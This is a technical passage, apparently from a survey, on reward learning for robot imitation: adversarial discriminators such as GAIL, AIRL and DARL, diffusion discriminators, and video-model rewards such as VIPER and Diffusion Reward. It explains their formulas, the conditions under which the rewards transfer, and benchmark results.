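Early in training, the learner gets a reward of 3.16 for raising the lid and 0.06 for moving elsewhere, and this difference guides it toward the lid. Once the learner matches the expert, every transition gets a reward of −log(0.5) ≈ 0.69. If an engineer froze this discriminator and trained a new agent on it, the agent would get the same reward for raising the lid as for waving its arm. If raising the lid ends the attempt, the agent would do best by never finishing, because each extra step adds another 0.69.

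In practice, the final discriminator can be worse than uninformative. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They then applied the saved discriminators to data from every stage of a separate agent's training. The early discriminators were good at telling clumsy running from the expert's, but the final ones gave clumsy running a higher reward than skilled running. Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an ability that their training data no longer require. By the end of training, the discriminator has gone a long time without data from clumsy running, which is what a new agent produces at first.

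### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward remains after training. Their method, AIRL, inserts the learner's own action probabilities into the formula:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Only the score *f* has to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2 everywhere, but now exp *f* must equal the expert's probability of choosing the action. If the expert chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, the actions' scores are ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. So the score still distinguishes good actions from bad ones after training, but it rewards the expert's choice of action, which makes it unsafe under new dynamics.

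AIRL therefore splits the score into two parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms containing *h* have the form of potential shaping. *h* is meant to capture everything specific to the training dynamics, so that *g* can be used as a reward elsewhere.

The earlier example with swapped controls illustrates this. Action *a* leads to state *x*, which has reward 1, and action *b* leads to state *y*, which has reward 0. The episode ends one step later, and γ is 0.9. An expert that maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on entropy, chooses *a* 71% of the time. The two actions then score −0.34 and −1.24. Both start from the same state, so *g* cannot explain the difference of 0.9, and the potential *h* must be 1 higher at *x* than at *y*. The potential comes from the reward the agent collects after arriving, so *g* is also exactly 1 higher at *x* than at *y*. After the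 swap, an agent trained on *g* chooses *b* and reaches *x*.

### When AIRL recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward up to a constant if the following conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does *g*.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The dynamics link all states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, and chains of such links must connect every state to every other.

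The proof also assumes that the expert maximises reward plus entropy and that training reaches its optimum.

The third condition fails for a robot on a chessboard that must move to an adjacent square at every step, without moving diagonally. From any square it can reach only squares of the other colour, so no link connects the two colours. With γ = 0.9, someone could add 9 to the reward for each white square and subtract 10 for each black one. From a white square, these changes cancel over every two steps, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The expert's behaviour therefore doesn't reveal whether the true reward includes them. But a new robot that can stand still can collect the extra 9 points on every step by staying on a white square. Letting the robot stand still during training would have created the missing links.

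This guarantee is consistent with Skalse and Abate's slippery-floor example, because the rewards there depended on both the start and the end of each move, while *g* depends on only one state. Fu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a learned reward can be safe under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

On HalfCheetah, in the environment where the expert had acted, this restriction lowered AIRL's score from 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions to 891.9 with a reward on states alone. AIRL also needs recordings that include actions, because its discriminator uses the probability of the expert's action under the learner's policy. A variant without actions exists, but it lacks this direct connection to the theorem.

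### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned reward could train a new policy after the environment changed. The new agent received no other reward, so the tests directly measure how well the learned reward can be reused under new dynamics, the second of the three kinds of novelty.

The first tests of AIRL used small random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, it matched the true reward, and a policy computed from it was optimal under new dynamics. When the learned reward depended on both state and action, the resulting policy did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new dynamics.

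In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. During training, it had to go left around a wall. For the test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall so that the point had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The policy that GAIL had learned in the original maze scored −29.9 in the new one. GAN-GCL, an older method that judges whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with a reward on states and actions and −41.8 with one on states alone.

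In the third test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that was not in any of the expert's recordings.

| Reward or policy used with the disabled ant | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
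| AIRL, reward on states | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

AIRL's reward clearly captured something about moving forwards, but the agent trained on it got only 41% of the score of the one trained on the true reward.

Later attempts to repeat these tests had mixed results. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports nearly expert scores for a modified version of AIRL on both the maze and the ant. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version that reuses old experience so that it needs less practice. Its reward failed to retrain the disabled ant and solved the altered maze, but with results that varied widely between runs. The paper suggests that the leg lengths Fu and colleagues chose may have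 made retraining easier. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a different method, reports that running AIRL on the ant with code from Fu and colleagues did not match the published performance. The reward learned by f-IRL did teach the disabled ant to crawl.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may explain some of this. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends learning the reward with PPO, which updates the policy only on fresh experience, then training the new policy with SAC, which also reuses old experience. According to the paper, a reward learned with SAC is not fully separated from the training dynamics. In the related study *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards learned with PPO gave the best results in one group of transfer tests, whichever of the two algorithms trained the new policy.

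### Keeping the old discriminators

Luo and colleagues designed DARL to address both forgetting and dependence on the training dynamics. DARL counters forgetting by saving the discriminator every five rounds and averaging the rewards from all the saved copies. Over 500 rounds, this gives 100 discriminators, including early ones that can still recognise a beginner.

To make the reward depend less on the dynamics, DARL encodes the state and the action separately before passing them to the discriminator. Another network learns to predict the next state from these codes, while the encoders are trained to make that prediction fail. If the codes contain little information about the next state, the discriminator has little basis for rewarding an action for the effect it had under the original dynamics. This allows DARL, unlike AIRL, to learn a reward that depends on actions.

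Luo and colleagues trained new policies on the learned reward in four walking and running tasks, with gravity varying from about half to almost twice Earth's. They measured "reward consistency", the share of policy updates on which the learned reward and the true reward moved in the same direction. Across the tasks, DARL scored 0.91 to 0.94, AIRL with a state-only reward scored 0.29 to 0.61, and GAIL scored 0.26 to 0.70. Policies trained on DARL's reward performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

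These figures are an imperfect comparison because Luo and colleagues evaluated each reward on the policies it had produced. The tasks also suit DARL better than state-only AIRL, since their standard rewards penalize effort, which depends on the action. Still, this is stronger evidence of reuse than the ant result because it covers four bodies and many values of gravity. DARL is sensitive to how strongly the encoders suppress information about the next state. Without suppression, the reward could train a policy under the original gravity but not under changed gravity.

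DARL uses the expert's actions, and only half of the method carries over easily to recordings without them. Anyone training GAIfO can save old discriminators and average them. But GAIfO's discriminator takes the next state as an input, so hiding information about that state would remove much of what the discriminator is supposed to judge.

A frozen discriminator can also be a starting point for another method. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses a reward from AIRL as prior knowledge in preference-based learning, which fits a reward to choices between pairs of behaviours. The researchers froze the AIRL reward from the millionth training step, when the policy succeeded in every evaluation. The preferences add another signal, so the method's success is not evidence that the frozen reward would work alone.

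### Diffusion models as discriminators

An ordinary discriminator compresses a whole transition into a single number and can overfit to a small set of expert recordings. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, use a diffusion model instead. Their method, DIFO, needs no actions. It adds random noise to the next state and asks a network to predict that noise, given the current state and a label that is either "expert" or "learner". A small error means that the transition is typical of that label. If L_E is the error under the expert label and L_A the error under the learner label, the discriminator is

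$$D(s,s') = \sigma\left(\lambda\,(L_A - L_E)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where λ sets the sensitivity. With λ = 1, L_E = 0.2 and L_A = 1.2, D is 0.73. If the two errors are equal, it is 0.5, so a diffusion discriminator also becomes uninformative when the learner matches the expert. Anyone implementing the method should note that the reward formula in the paper, log(1 − D), falls as D rises, although the text says that a higher D should earn more. The GAIfO reward, −log(1 − D), has the intended direction.

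Huang and colleagues tested DIFO on eight simulated tasks, with expert data ranging from 100 transitions for closing a drawer to 36,000 for moving a point through a maze. They fixed the episode length in every task except a car race, so that it would not reveal information about success. DIFO matched or beat the best competing method on every task. The competing methods included GAIfO and a version of AIRL without actions. With 200 demonstrations, DIFO steered an ant through a maze with about 80% success.

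The learner's own data was essential. When Huang and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the expert's data alone, froze it and used its error as a penalty, the policy did poorly on every task but the drawer. They explain that a policy can find states that the frozen model denoises well but that look nothing like the expert's. DIFO can correct such mistakes because it keeps updating its model.

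Huang and colleagues also suggest that DIFO's reward generalises well to states the expert never visited. Their evidence is a plot from a toy problem with a one-dimensional state, where DIFO's reward falls gradually away from the expert data, while GAIfO's drops abruptly. A gradual slope could help a learner return to states the expert visited. However, they did not test whether the frozen reward could train a new agent in a changed environment.

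### Unseen starting positions and goals

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested a similar discriminator outside the range of the expert data. Their method, DRAIL, uses state-action pairs, so the recordings must include actions. In one task, a robot arm pushes a block to a target. The expert recordings contain 20,311 transitions, and the researchers randomly varied the starting positions and targets up to twice as much as in the recordings. In another task, a simulated hand turns a block. For a maze task, they also used recordings that covered a smaller share of the possible starts and goals. These are new states in a known task, the first kind of novelty.

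The table gives success rates for some of these tests. Behavioural cloning and Diffusion Policy, which uses a diffusion model to choose actions, learn only from the recordings. The other three also learn from practice. DiffAIL is an earlier method whose diffusion discriminator lacks the separate labels for expert and learner.

| Method | Push, same variation | Push, double variation | Turn block, double variation | Maze, 25% of starts and goals recorded |
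|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 96.0% | 64.4% | 85.0% | 52.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 98.6% | 79.2% | 92.7% | 52.0% |
| GAIL | 94.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 33.1% |
| DiffAIL | 98.1% | 40.9% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| DRAIL | 97.9% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

DRAIL did not do best in every test. With 1.75 times the original variation in the task where the arm picks up the block, DRAIL succeeded 49.9% of the time, with large differences between runs, while Diffusion Policy succeeded 76.1% of the time. On a task where an ant walks to a target, DRAIL and GAIL both succeeded about 30% of the time at the highest noise level.

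Lai and colleagues trained the agents in the settings with more variation and let the discriminator keep learning there, rather than reusing a fixed reward learned under the original conditions. The comparison with GAIL, which also practised in those settings, suggests that a diffusion discriminator gives better guidance when the learner starts outside the expert's range. The comparison with behavioural cloning also reflects the benefit of practice. Neither comparison shows how the reward would perform in a setting where the discriminator had never trained.

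### When the learner can practise where the expert acted

Adversarial imitation is a good choice when the learner can practise in the setting where the expert data were recorded and the goal is a policy for that setting. Continued updates to the discriminator then help because they correct its errors on the learner's current behaviour. The method needs no hand-written reward, but it does need enough practice time for the policy and discriminator to train together.

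The recordings should also match what the learner can produce. If they show a human hand and the learner is a metal gripper, the discriminator can tell the two apart by colour. It may then output D = 0.001 whether or not the lid rises, so every transition earns a reward of about 0.001 and the learner gets almost no guidance. A difference in arm length can cause the same problem even when the discriminator receives positions instead of images. Burnwal and colleagues describe one method that first identifies which expert transitions the learner can reproduce, and another for slight differences between a simulator and the real world.

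The discriminator's accuracy is a poor measure of progress. Accuracy near 50% may mean the learner has matched the expert, or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the remaining differences. *TAD* also warns that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge. For the lid, the builder should therefore use the two-condition success check to decide when to stop training.

If the robot must later work in a kitchen where nobody recorded an expert, further adversarial training there may teach the discriminator to recognise the kitchen instead of the skill. The builder then needs a reward that stays fixed. One option is a state-only reward from AIRL, if the recordings include actions and the task meets AIRL's conditions. Another is a video model fitted once to the expert recordings, as in VIPER.

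## Rewards from how likely a video model finds the behaviour

VIPER, the method of Escontrela and colleagues, fits a video model to the expert recordings once, freezes it, and rewards the agent with the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each new frame. This avoids relying on a discriminator that keeps changing during training. *Robotic Video World Models* still lists prediction likelihood among the ways to get a reward from a video model.

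### From a frame to a reward

VIPER uses two networks. The first compresses each 64 × 64 pixel frame into a small grid of codes, each of which is one of 1,024 entries in a learned catalogue of image patches. The grid is 8 × 8 for the DeepMind Control Suite and 16 × 16 for RLBench and Atari video games, where the images have more detail.

The second network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It predicts the codes of a frame one at a time, from the codes before them in the same frame and from earlier frames. Training raises the probability it gives to the codes that actually come next in the expert videos. The log-likelihood of a whole video is then a sum over its frames, and VIPER uses each frame's term as the reward for that step:

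$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_t)$$

The model looks back only *k* frames because a longer history takes more compute to process. It computes the likelihood of the image's codes rather than of the image itself, but Escontrela and colleagues found this a good enough approximation. Computing this likelihood takes one pass through the network, which is much faster than generating a video.

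Suppose a frame has 64 codes and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The reward is 64 × ln 0.9 ≈ −6.7. If the gripper is in the wrong place and the four codes that cover it each have a probability of 0.01, the reward falls to −24.7. If the gripper is in the right place but the room is darker, so that every code has a probability of 0.6, the reward is −32.7. The darker room lowers the reward more because the formula adds up prediction errors from the whole image, whether or not they matter for the task.

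This reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive. An agent that can end an episode early may therefore do so to avoid further penalties. GAIfO's discriminator reward is always positive, which encourages the agent to keep the episode going instead. Control Suite episodes have a fixed length, so they avoid this problem, but anyone using the reward on a task that can end early in failure would need to shift the reward or penalise failure.

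### Why the likeliest behaviour is not the expert's

Maximising likelihood alone would not reproduce expert behaviour, for the reason shown by the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A run of 1,000 heads is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular run with 600 heads, but more than 10²⁹⁰ different runs have 600 heads, so getting 600 heads is far more likely overall. Similarly, the most likely image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background, although no training image is empty.

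Escontrela and colleagues therefore aim to match the distribution of expert videos. Let *q* be the distribution of videos the agent produces and *p* the distribution the model has learned. The KL divergence between them splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(x) - \ln p(x)] = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] - H(q)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the agent's videos. Minimising the divergence means maximising the expected log-likelihood plus the entropy. Both terms are sums over steps, so the agent's reward at each step should be the log-likelihood of the frame plus a bonus for unpredictability. The table shows this for an agent that imitates the coin by choosing how often to produce heads.

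| Agent's share of heads | Expected log-likelihood per toss | Entropy per toss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 60% | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |

Likelihood alone is highest for an agent that always produces heads, while the sum is highest for one that produces heads as often as the coin does. With half the weight on the entropy, the best agent would produce 69% heads, and with double the weight, 55%.

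The entropy of an agent's videos is hard to compute, so VIPER replaces it with an exploration bonus weighted by β. One version of the bonus, Plan2Explore, trains several models to predict what happens next and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. The other, random network distillation (RND), rewards observations on which a network trained on the agent's experience still makes large errors. Both bonuses tend to shrink as the agent gets to know its environment, whereas entropy doesn't depend on how familiar the environment is. The derivation therefore supports adding a bonus, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will match the expert. In tests on the Control Suite, behaviour collapsed without the bonus and improved as β increased.

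Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, had started from the same divergence and kept the entropy term. Their method, FORM, trains a second model on the agent's observations and uses the expert model's log-likelihood minus the second model's as the reward. An agent that always produces heads then earns ln 0.6 − ln 1 = −0.51 per toss, and one that matches the coin earns 0. This follows the derivation more closely, but the second model has to keep training with the agent. Once the agent matches the expert, the reward is 0 everywhere, so, like a finished discriminator, it could not train a new agent, and only the expert model can be reused.

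FORM also provides evidence that predicting the next observation can be more robust than classifying observations. Jaegle and colleagues gave each method 1,000 demonstrations of each of 13 Control Suite tasks, as exact states instead of images. FORM did about as well as a carefully tuned version of GAIfO. They then added eight irrelevant binary numbers that stayed constant within an episode to the state. When the expert data contained only ten different patterns of these numbers, FORM kept its performance, while GAIfO's dropped considerably. A discriminator can use an unfamiliar pattern to identify the agent, whatever the agent does, while a predictive model only has to carry the pattern over to the next step.

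Jaegle and colleagues found that the expert model's training likelihood, which measures its fit to the expert data, was a poor predictor of how well the agent would imitate the expert. They had to train an agent to find out whether the model gave a good reward.

### Results on 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 Control Suite tasks, seven Atari games and six RLBench tasks. For Control Suite and Atari, they trained expert agents on the task reward, ran 1,000 episodes per task and kept the best 50 or 100. For RLBench, a motion planner with access to exact positions produced 100 recordings per task. New agents then learned from images, with VIPER's reward and exploration bonus but no task reward.

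The main comparison was with "task oracle" agents trained on the task reward. VIPER came close to the oracle in Atari and in the Control Suite, where the oracle had the advantage of dense rewards and exact states. In RLBench, VIPER did better than the oracle, because the task reward there is sparse and VIPER gives feedback at every step. In all three suites, the new agents practised in the same environments where the experts had acted.

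AMP did so badly in the Control Suite that Escontrela and colleagues stopped its runs early. It did much worse with expert videos of all the tasks than with videos of only the task at hand, possibly because the discriminator labelled every frame of the current task as the agent's. If half of the discriminator's training frames come from expert videos of 15 tasks, and half from an agent attempting one of them, it can be right 97% of the time by recognising the task, regardless of how well the agent performs it. VIPER's model has no such shortcut, because it trains only on expert videos.

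The comparison is weaker evidence about AMP used as its developers intended. In *AMP* (2021), the agent receives a task reward as well as the discriminator's reward, and the discriminator receives selected measurements, such as joint rotations and the positions of hands and feet. In the tests against VIPER, the discriminator received images, and its reward was the agent's only guide to the task.

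The choice of video model also had a large effect. MaskGIT, which predicts many codes in parallel, did much worse than the transformer and made reward computation about eight times slower. Agents trained with a third model, which predicted a compact summary of future frames instead of codes, often held a single pose. Longer histories improved performance, with diminishing returns.

### What was new in the saucepan test

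The recordings behind VIPER's test with the Panda arm and the saucepan lid covered 33 different tasks, divided between the two arms as follows.

| Arm | 20 shared tasks | 3 further tasks | 10 further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer | Recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Panda | Recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |

Lifting the lid was one of three tasks recorded only on the Sawyer. The model had trained on videos of the Sawyer doing this task and of the Panda doing 30 others, and had to combine the two. It also received a task label from a fixed list, and had learned that label's meaning from the Sawyer videos. A task that neither arm had performed would have no trained label, so this version of VIPER could not score it properly.

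The model scored expert videos above random movement and was used to train an agent successfully. Given a single starting frame, it also generated a plausible video of the Panda performing the task. The training result is a single learning curve for one of the 13 combinations missing from the recordings.

The likelihood comparison is an easy test, since a randomly moving arm looks nothing like an expert. Scoring a video in which the fingers close just beside the knob would be a harder test. It is also unclear how much of the success came from the Sawyer videos. Training an agent on the exploration bonus alone would have shown how much the learned reward contributed. Training a model without the Sawyer's lid videos would have shown whether a reward for typical Panda movements was already enough.

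### High rewards for standing still

At RLBench's full frame rate, the video model gave high likelihood to videos in which nothing moved, and the trained arms rarely touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suggest this happened because the recorded arms start slowly and the simulator takes many small steps, so neighbouring frames look almost the same and repeating the previous frame is a good prediction. They got better results by using only every fourth frame, which makes the expert's movement more visible.

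The weakness also appears in real videos. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, duplicating frames in expert recordings, so that the robot stopped making progress, raised VIPER's average reward by 7.0% on one dataset and 5.3% on another. Shuffling sections of the videos lowered it by 6.0% and 11.8%. VIPER's reward thus penalised events in the wrong order but not a lack of progress.

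Standing still is one example of a broader preference for predictable situations. Suppose experts go left around an obstacle half the time and right half the time. Either choice gives the agent a reward of ln 0.5 = −0.69, while a step of waiting in front of the obstacle might give ln 0.99 = −0.01. In the exact derivation, the entropy term offsets the penalty for choosing a side, but an exploration bonus that has faded does not. Escontrela and colleagues warn that agents may seek out predictable states if the environment is random or the demonstrator inconsistent.

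A familiar task can reach an unfamiliar state, as happened in Pong, a simple game of table tennis. In the expert videos, the opponent never scores. Once the opponent scored against the learning agent, the scoreboard showed a number that had never appeared there in the videos, and the agent's play became erratic. The researchers masked the scoreboard, which made play more stable and improved performance. This worked because they knew which part of the image was irrelevant. In a kitchen, the irrelevant part might be a clock, a shadow or a person walking past.

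Compression can also remove details that matter. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a code grid that was too small failed to represent the ball. Two frames that differed only in the ball's position would then get the same reward. In the lid task, the codes could similarly leave out the contact between the fingers and the knob.

A later test suggests that these problems can outweigh the benefits even on tasks the experts performed. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, agents received a sparse task reward and an exploration bonus. Adding a reward from VIPER, trained on expert videos of the same tasks, lowered the average success rate from 56.8% to 39.9% on 12 Meta-World tasks and from 74.6% to 40.9% on four tasks from ManiSkill, another simulated suite. The researchers were promoting a competing method, and they used the same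 reward weights for every learned reward, which may not have suited VIPER. Still, moving the camera or changing the lighting in Meta-World videos altered VIPER's reward by 41% to 50%, although the robot's behaviour was the same.

### Simple images and high likelihood

A model of expert videos may give high likelihood to videos unlike them, because models of single images can make this mistake. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the likelihood of other images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. For one of their models, new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464, photographs of house numbers 2.389, and images of a single flat colour 0.589. House numbers also had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10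 photographs under an autoregressive model, the same broad type that VIPER uses.

The reason has to do with how much the images vary. Suppose a model has learned that the brightness of each pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average log-density of the training pixels is −1.42. Pixels from another set of images, with the same mean but half the standard deviation, average −1.04. Their likelihood is higher because they lie closer to the centre of the curve, even if the images show something different. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. They also found that making an image greyer could raise its likelihood.

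*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared the likelihood of images with their compressed file size. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was stronger than −0.9, so images that compressed well had a high likelihood almost regardless of what they showed. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes "simpler" data as especially prone to this error.

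An agent makes the problem worse because it searches for high rewards. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a similar search for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood. The search found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. A robot might get a similar result by moving its arm in front of the camera, replacing a detailed scene with a plain surface that hardly changes.

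This is only indirect evidence about VIPER, which scores each frame given the frames before it. The first frame with the camera covered could be very unlikely, and only the later ones easy to predict. But the agent would get a low reward only for the change, and could then collect high rewards for the rest of the episode. VIPER can also score good behaviour too low. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffusion Reward* that VIPER's reward dropped noticeably on unfamiliar expert videos, even though the behaviour in them was optimal.

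One possible correction is to account for how simple the image is. Serrà and colleagues score how unfamiliar an image is as

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where L(x) is its compressed size, with both terms in bits per dimension. A flat image has a small L(x), which cancels much of the advantage it gets from being simple. The researchers measured how often an unfamiliar image scored as more unfamiliar than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. For an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised this figure from 8% to 93% for house numbers. For CIFAR-100, a different set of everyday photographs, it went only from 53% to 54%. The correction might therefore catch a covered camera but miss a failed grasp that looks much like a successful one. Serrà and colleagues tested it for detecting unfamiliar images, not for training agents.

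### Experts with a different colour or body

VIPER needs expert videos from the environment where the agent will practise, which Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge are often hard to get. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, address this by translating the agent's images before scoring them. Their method, XIPER, needs expert videos from one setting and recordings of random behaviour from both. A translation network *T* uses the random recordings to learn to make images from the agent's setting look like images from the expert's. It does not need matching pairs of images. The reward is then VIPER's reward applied to the translated frames:

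$$r_t = \ln p\left(T(x_t) \mid T(x_{t-k}), \dots, T(x_{t-1})\right) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{explore}}$$

Both networks stay frozen while the agent trains. Yang and colleagues collected 50 episodes per task in each setting and trained agents for 10 million steps, with three runs per task. In eight Control Suite tasks, the expert was orange and the learner grey. In three others, the learner had a thicker body, which changed its dynamics as well as its appearance. These tests cover the second kind of novelty, because the expert videos showed every task. The agents received an exploration bonus but no task reward.

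XIPER did better than VIPER and two adversarial methods on most tasks. According to the results caption, it came first on 9 of 12, although the two groups contain only 11 tasks. VIPER coped reasonably well with the change of colour without translation, but its performance collapsed when the body changed. This qualifies the saucepan result, where VIPER's model had trained on many videos of the arm it later scored, whereas here it had no videos of the thicker body.

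In these tests, removing the exploration bonus improved performance on some tasks but made it much worse on others, such as the running task. Escontrela and colleagues had found a more consistent benefit from the bonus, so the right weight for it probably depends on the task.

Translation quality mattered more. When Yang and colleagues used a slightly worse translation network, the agent could still learn some movement tasks, but it failed completely at balancing a pole, which is sensitive to small errors in the apparent angle. A translator trained on random behaviour may also have few examples of the precise movements that come late in a task. Random movement would rarely produce an image of a gripper holding the lid's knob, so the translation would be least reliable where the reward must distinguish a firm grasp from a near miss.

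Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a real robot arm that had to reach a target, using expert videos from a simulator. The translator removed cables and other hardware from the images, and the resulting rewards rose and fell with the task reward on recordings of random movement. They did not train a policy on these rewards, so the test does not show whether the real arm could learn from them.

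## Rewards from diffusion models trained on expert video

Diffusion Reward (Huang et al.) changes VIPER in two ways so that unfamiliar expert videos still score well. It replaces the transformer with a diffusion model, and it rewards the agent for being in situations where the model's predictions of what will happen next vary little, whether or not they are correct.

A diffusion model is a network trained on images that are corrupted a little at a time until only noise is left, and it learns to reverse each step. It can then turn fresh noise into an image, and different starting noise produces a different image. Like VIPER, Diffusion Reward works on 8 × 8 grids of codes, so its noise consists of random codes. Its network also receives the two most recent frames and predicts the next one.

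### How Diffusion Reward scores a step

Huang and colleagues collected 20 expert videos for each of seven Meta-World tasks and 50 for each of three Adroit tasks, without task labels. They gave the trained model frames from Meta-World videos of varying quality, generated several continuations, and measured how much the continuations differed. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.017 after expert frames, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions had been random, and 0.060 when all of them had been. The values varied widely within each group, so this difference separates good behaviour from bad on average but not reliably for individual frames.

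The reward is the negative entropy of the model's prediction:

$$-H\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde z\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\ln p(\tilde z\mid c)\right]$$

Here *c* stands for the recent frames and $\tilde z$ for a next frame the model generates. The reward is the log probability the model assigns to a frame it generates, averaged over many such frames. It is close to 0 if the model nearly always generates the same frame, and strongly negative if the model's output is spread over many frames, because each then has a low probability.

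A diffusion model can't calculate this probability directly, so Huang and colleagues use a lower bound:

$$r^{\text{ce}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\frac{p(\tilde z_i^{0:T}\mid c)}{q(\tilde z_i^{1:T}\mid \tilde z_i^{0}, c)}$$

Each generated frame starts as noise, $\tilde z^T$, and ends as a finished frame, $\tilde z^0$. The numerator is the probability the model assigns to the whole path from noise to finished frame. The denominator is the probability that corrupting the finished frame would produce the same path in reverse. An expanded version in the paper's appendix adds the KL terms, but the bound requires subtracting them.

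Huang and colleagues generate only one frame per step (*M* = 1), so the estimate is noisy. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a single sample gives −0.51 for heads or −0.92 for tails, and the average over many tosses approaches the true value of −0.67. Generating four frames cut the speed from 86 to 46 frames per second and made learning stall partway. Removing the randomness from generation also hurt performance. Huang and colleagues conclude that a noisy reward helps the agent explore.

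The agent's actual next frame does not appear in the formula. It affects the reward only one step later, when it becomes part of the history.

The size of the entropy estimate varies a lot between tasks, so the method standardises it, using the mean and standard deviation over the expert videos:

$$\bar r^{\text{ce}} = \frac{r^{\text{ce}} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The full reward then adds two other signals:

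$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar r^{\text{ce}} + \alpha\, r^{\text{explore}} + \beta\, r^{\text{task}}$$

The exploration bonus is RND, one of the two bonuses that VIPER uses, and the task reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set α = 0.95 and β = 1. Suppose the expert videos' scores average −40, with a standard deviation of 10. A step that scores −70 is three standard deviations below the average, so it contributes 0.05 × −3 = −0.15, while success contributes 1.

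Performance fell with exploration alone (α = 1) and when α was much lower than 0.95. The exception was Adroit's pen-turning task, where the exploration bonus led to the hand dropping the pen, so Huang and colleagues set α to 0.

### Why entropy might carry over better than likelihood

Suppose the model gives a 99% probability that one patch of the next frame will show the lid and 1% that it will show the background, because the recorded experts all lifted the lid quickly. A new expert lifts it more slowly, and the patch still shows the background. VIPER's likelihood reward for that patch is ln 0.01 = −4.61. The negative entropy is −0.06, because it depends only on how confident the prediction was, not on whether it was right. A likelihood reward thus penalises harmless differences between experts, while an entropy reward does not, as long as the model still makes a confident prediction.

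Huang and colleagues tested this by pairing each type of reward with each type of video model. They scored expert videos used in training, expert videos kept out of training, and videos with 25% random actions, then averaged the scores over seven Meta-World tasks. With entropy, the held-out expert videos scored nearly as high as the training videos, and the diffusion model strengthened the effect. The pattern was less clear on Adroit, where the diffusion model gave the flawed videos higher rewards than VIPER's type of model did. Entropy still worked better than likelihood with both models.

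The same tolerance applies to mistakes. If the lid slips out of the gripper, the unexpected frame does not by itself lower the reward. The reward falls only if the model's predictions of what will follow become less certain.

### Training on tasks no expert had recorded

Huang and colleagues' boldest claim for Diffusion Reward is that it works "zero-shot", meaning on tasks absent from the expert videos. They first tested this by scoring behaviour of varying quality on 15 other Meta-World tasks. Better behaviour still tended to score higher, but the differences were smaller than on the training tasks.

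They then used the frozen reward to train agents on five unseen tasks. Diffusion Reward clearly outperformed both VIPER's reward and exploration alone on all five. On three more tasks, chosen at random, it beat VIPER on most, but its advantage over exploration alone was less consistent. Huang and colleagues point out only one such advantage, faster early progress on "Reach Wall", where the arm must reach a target past a wall.

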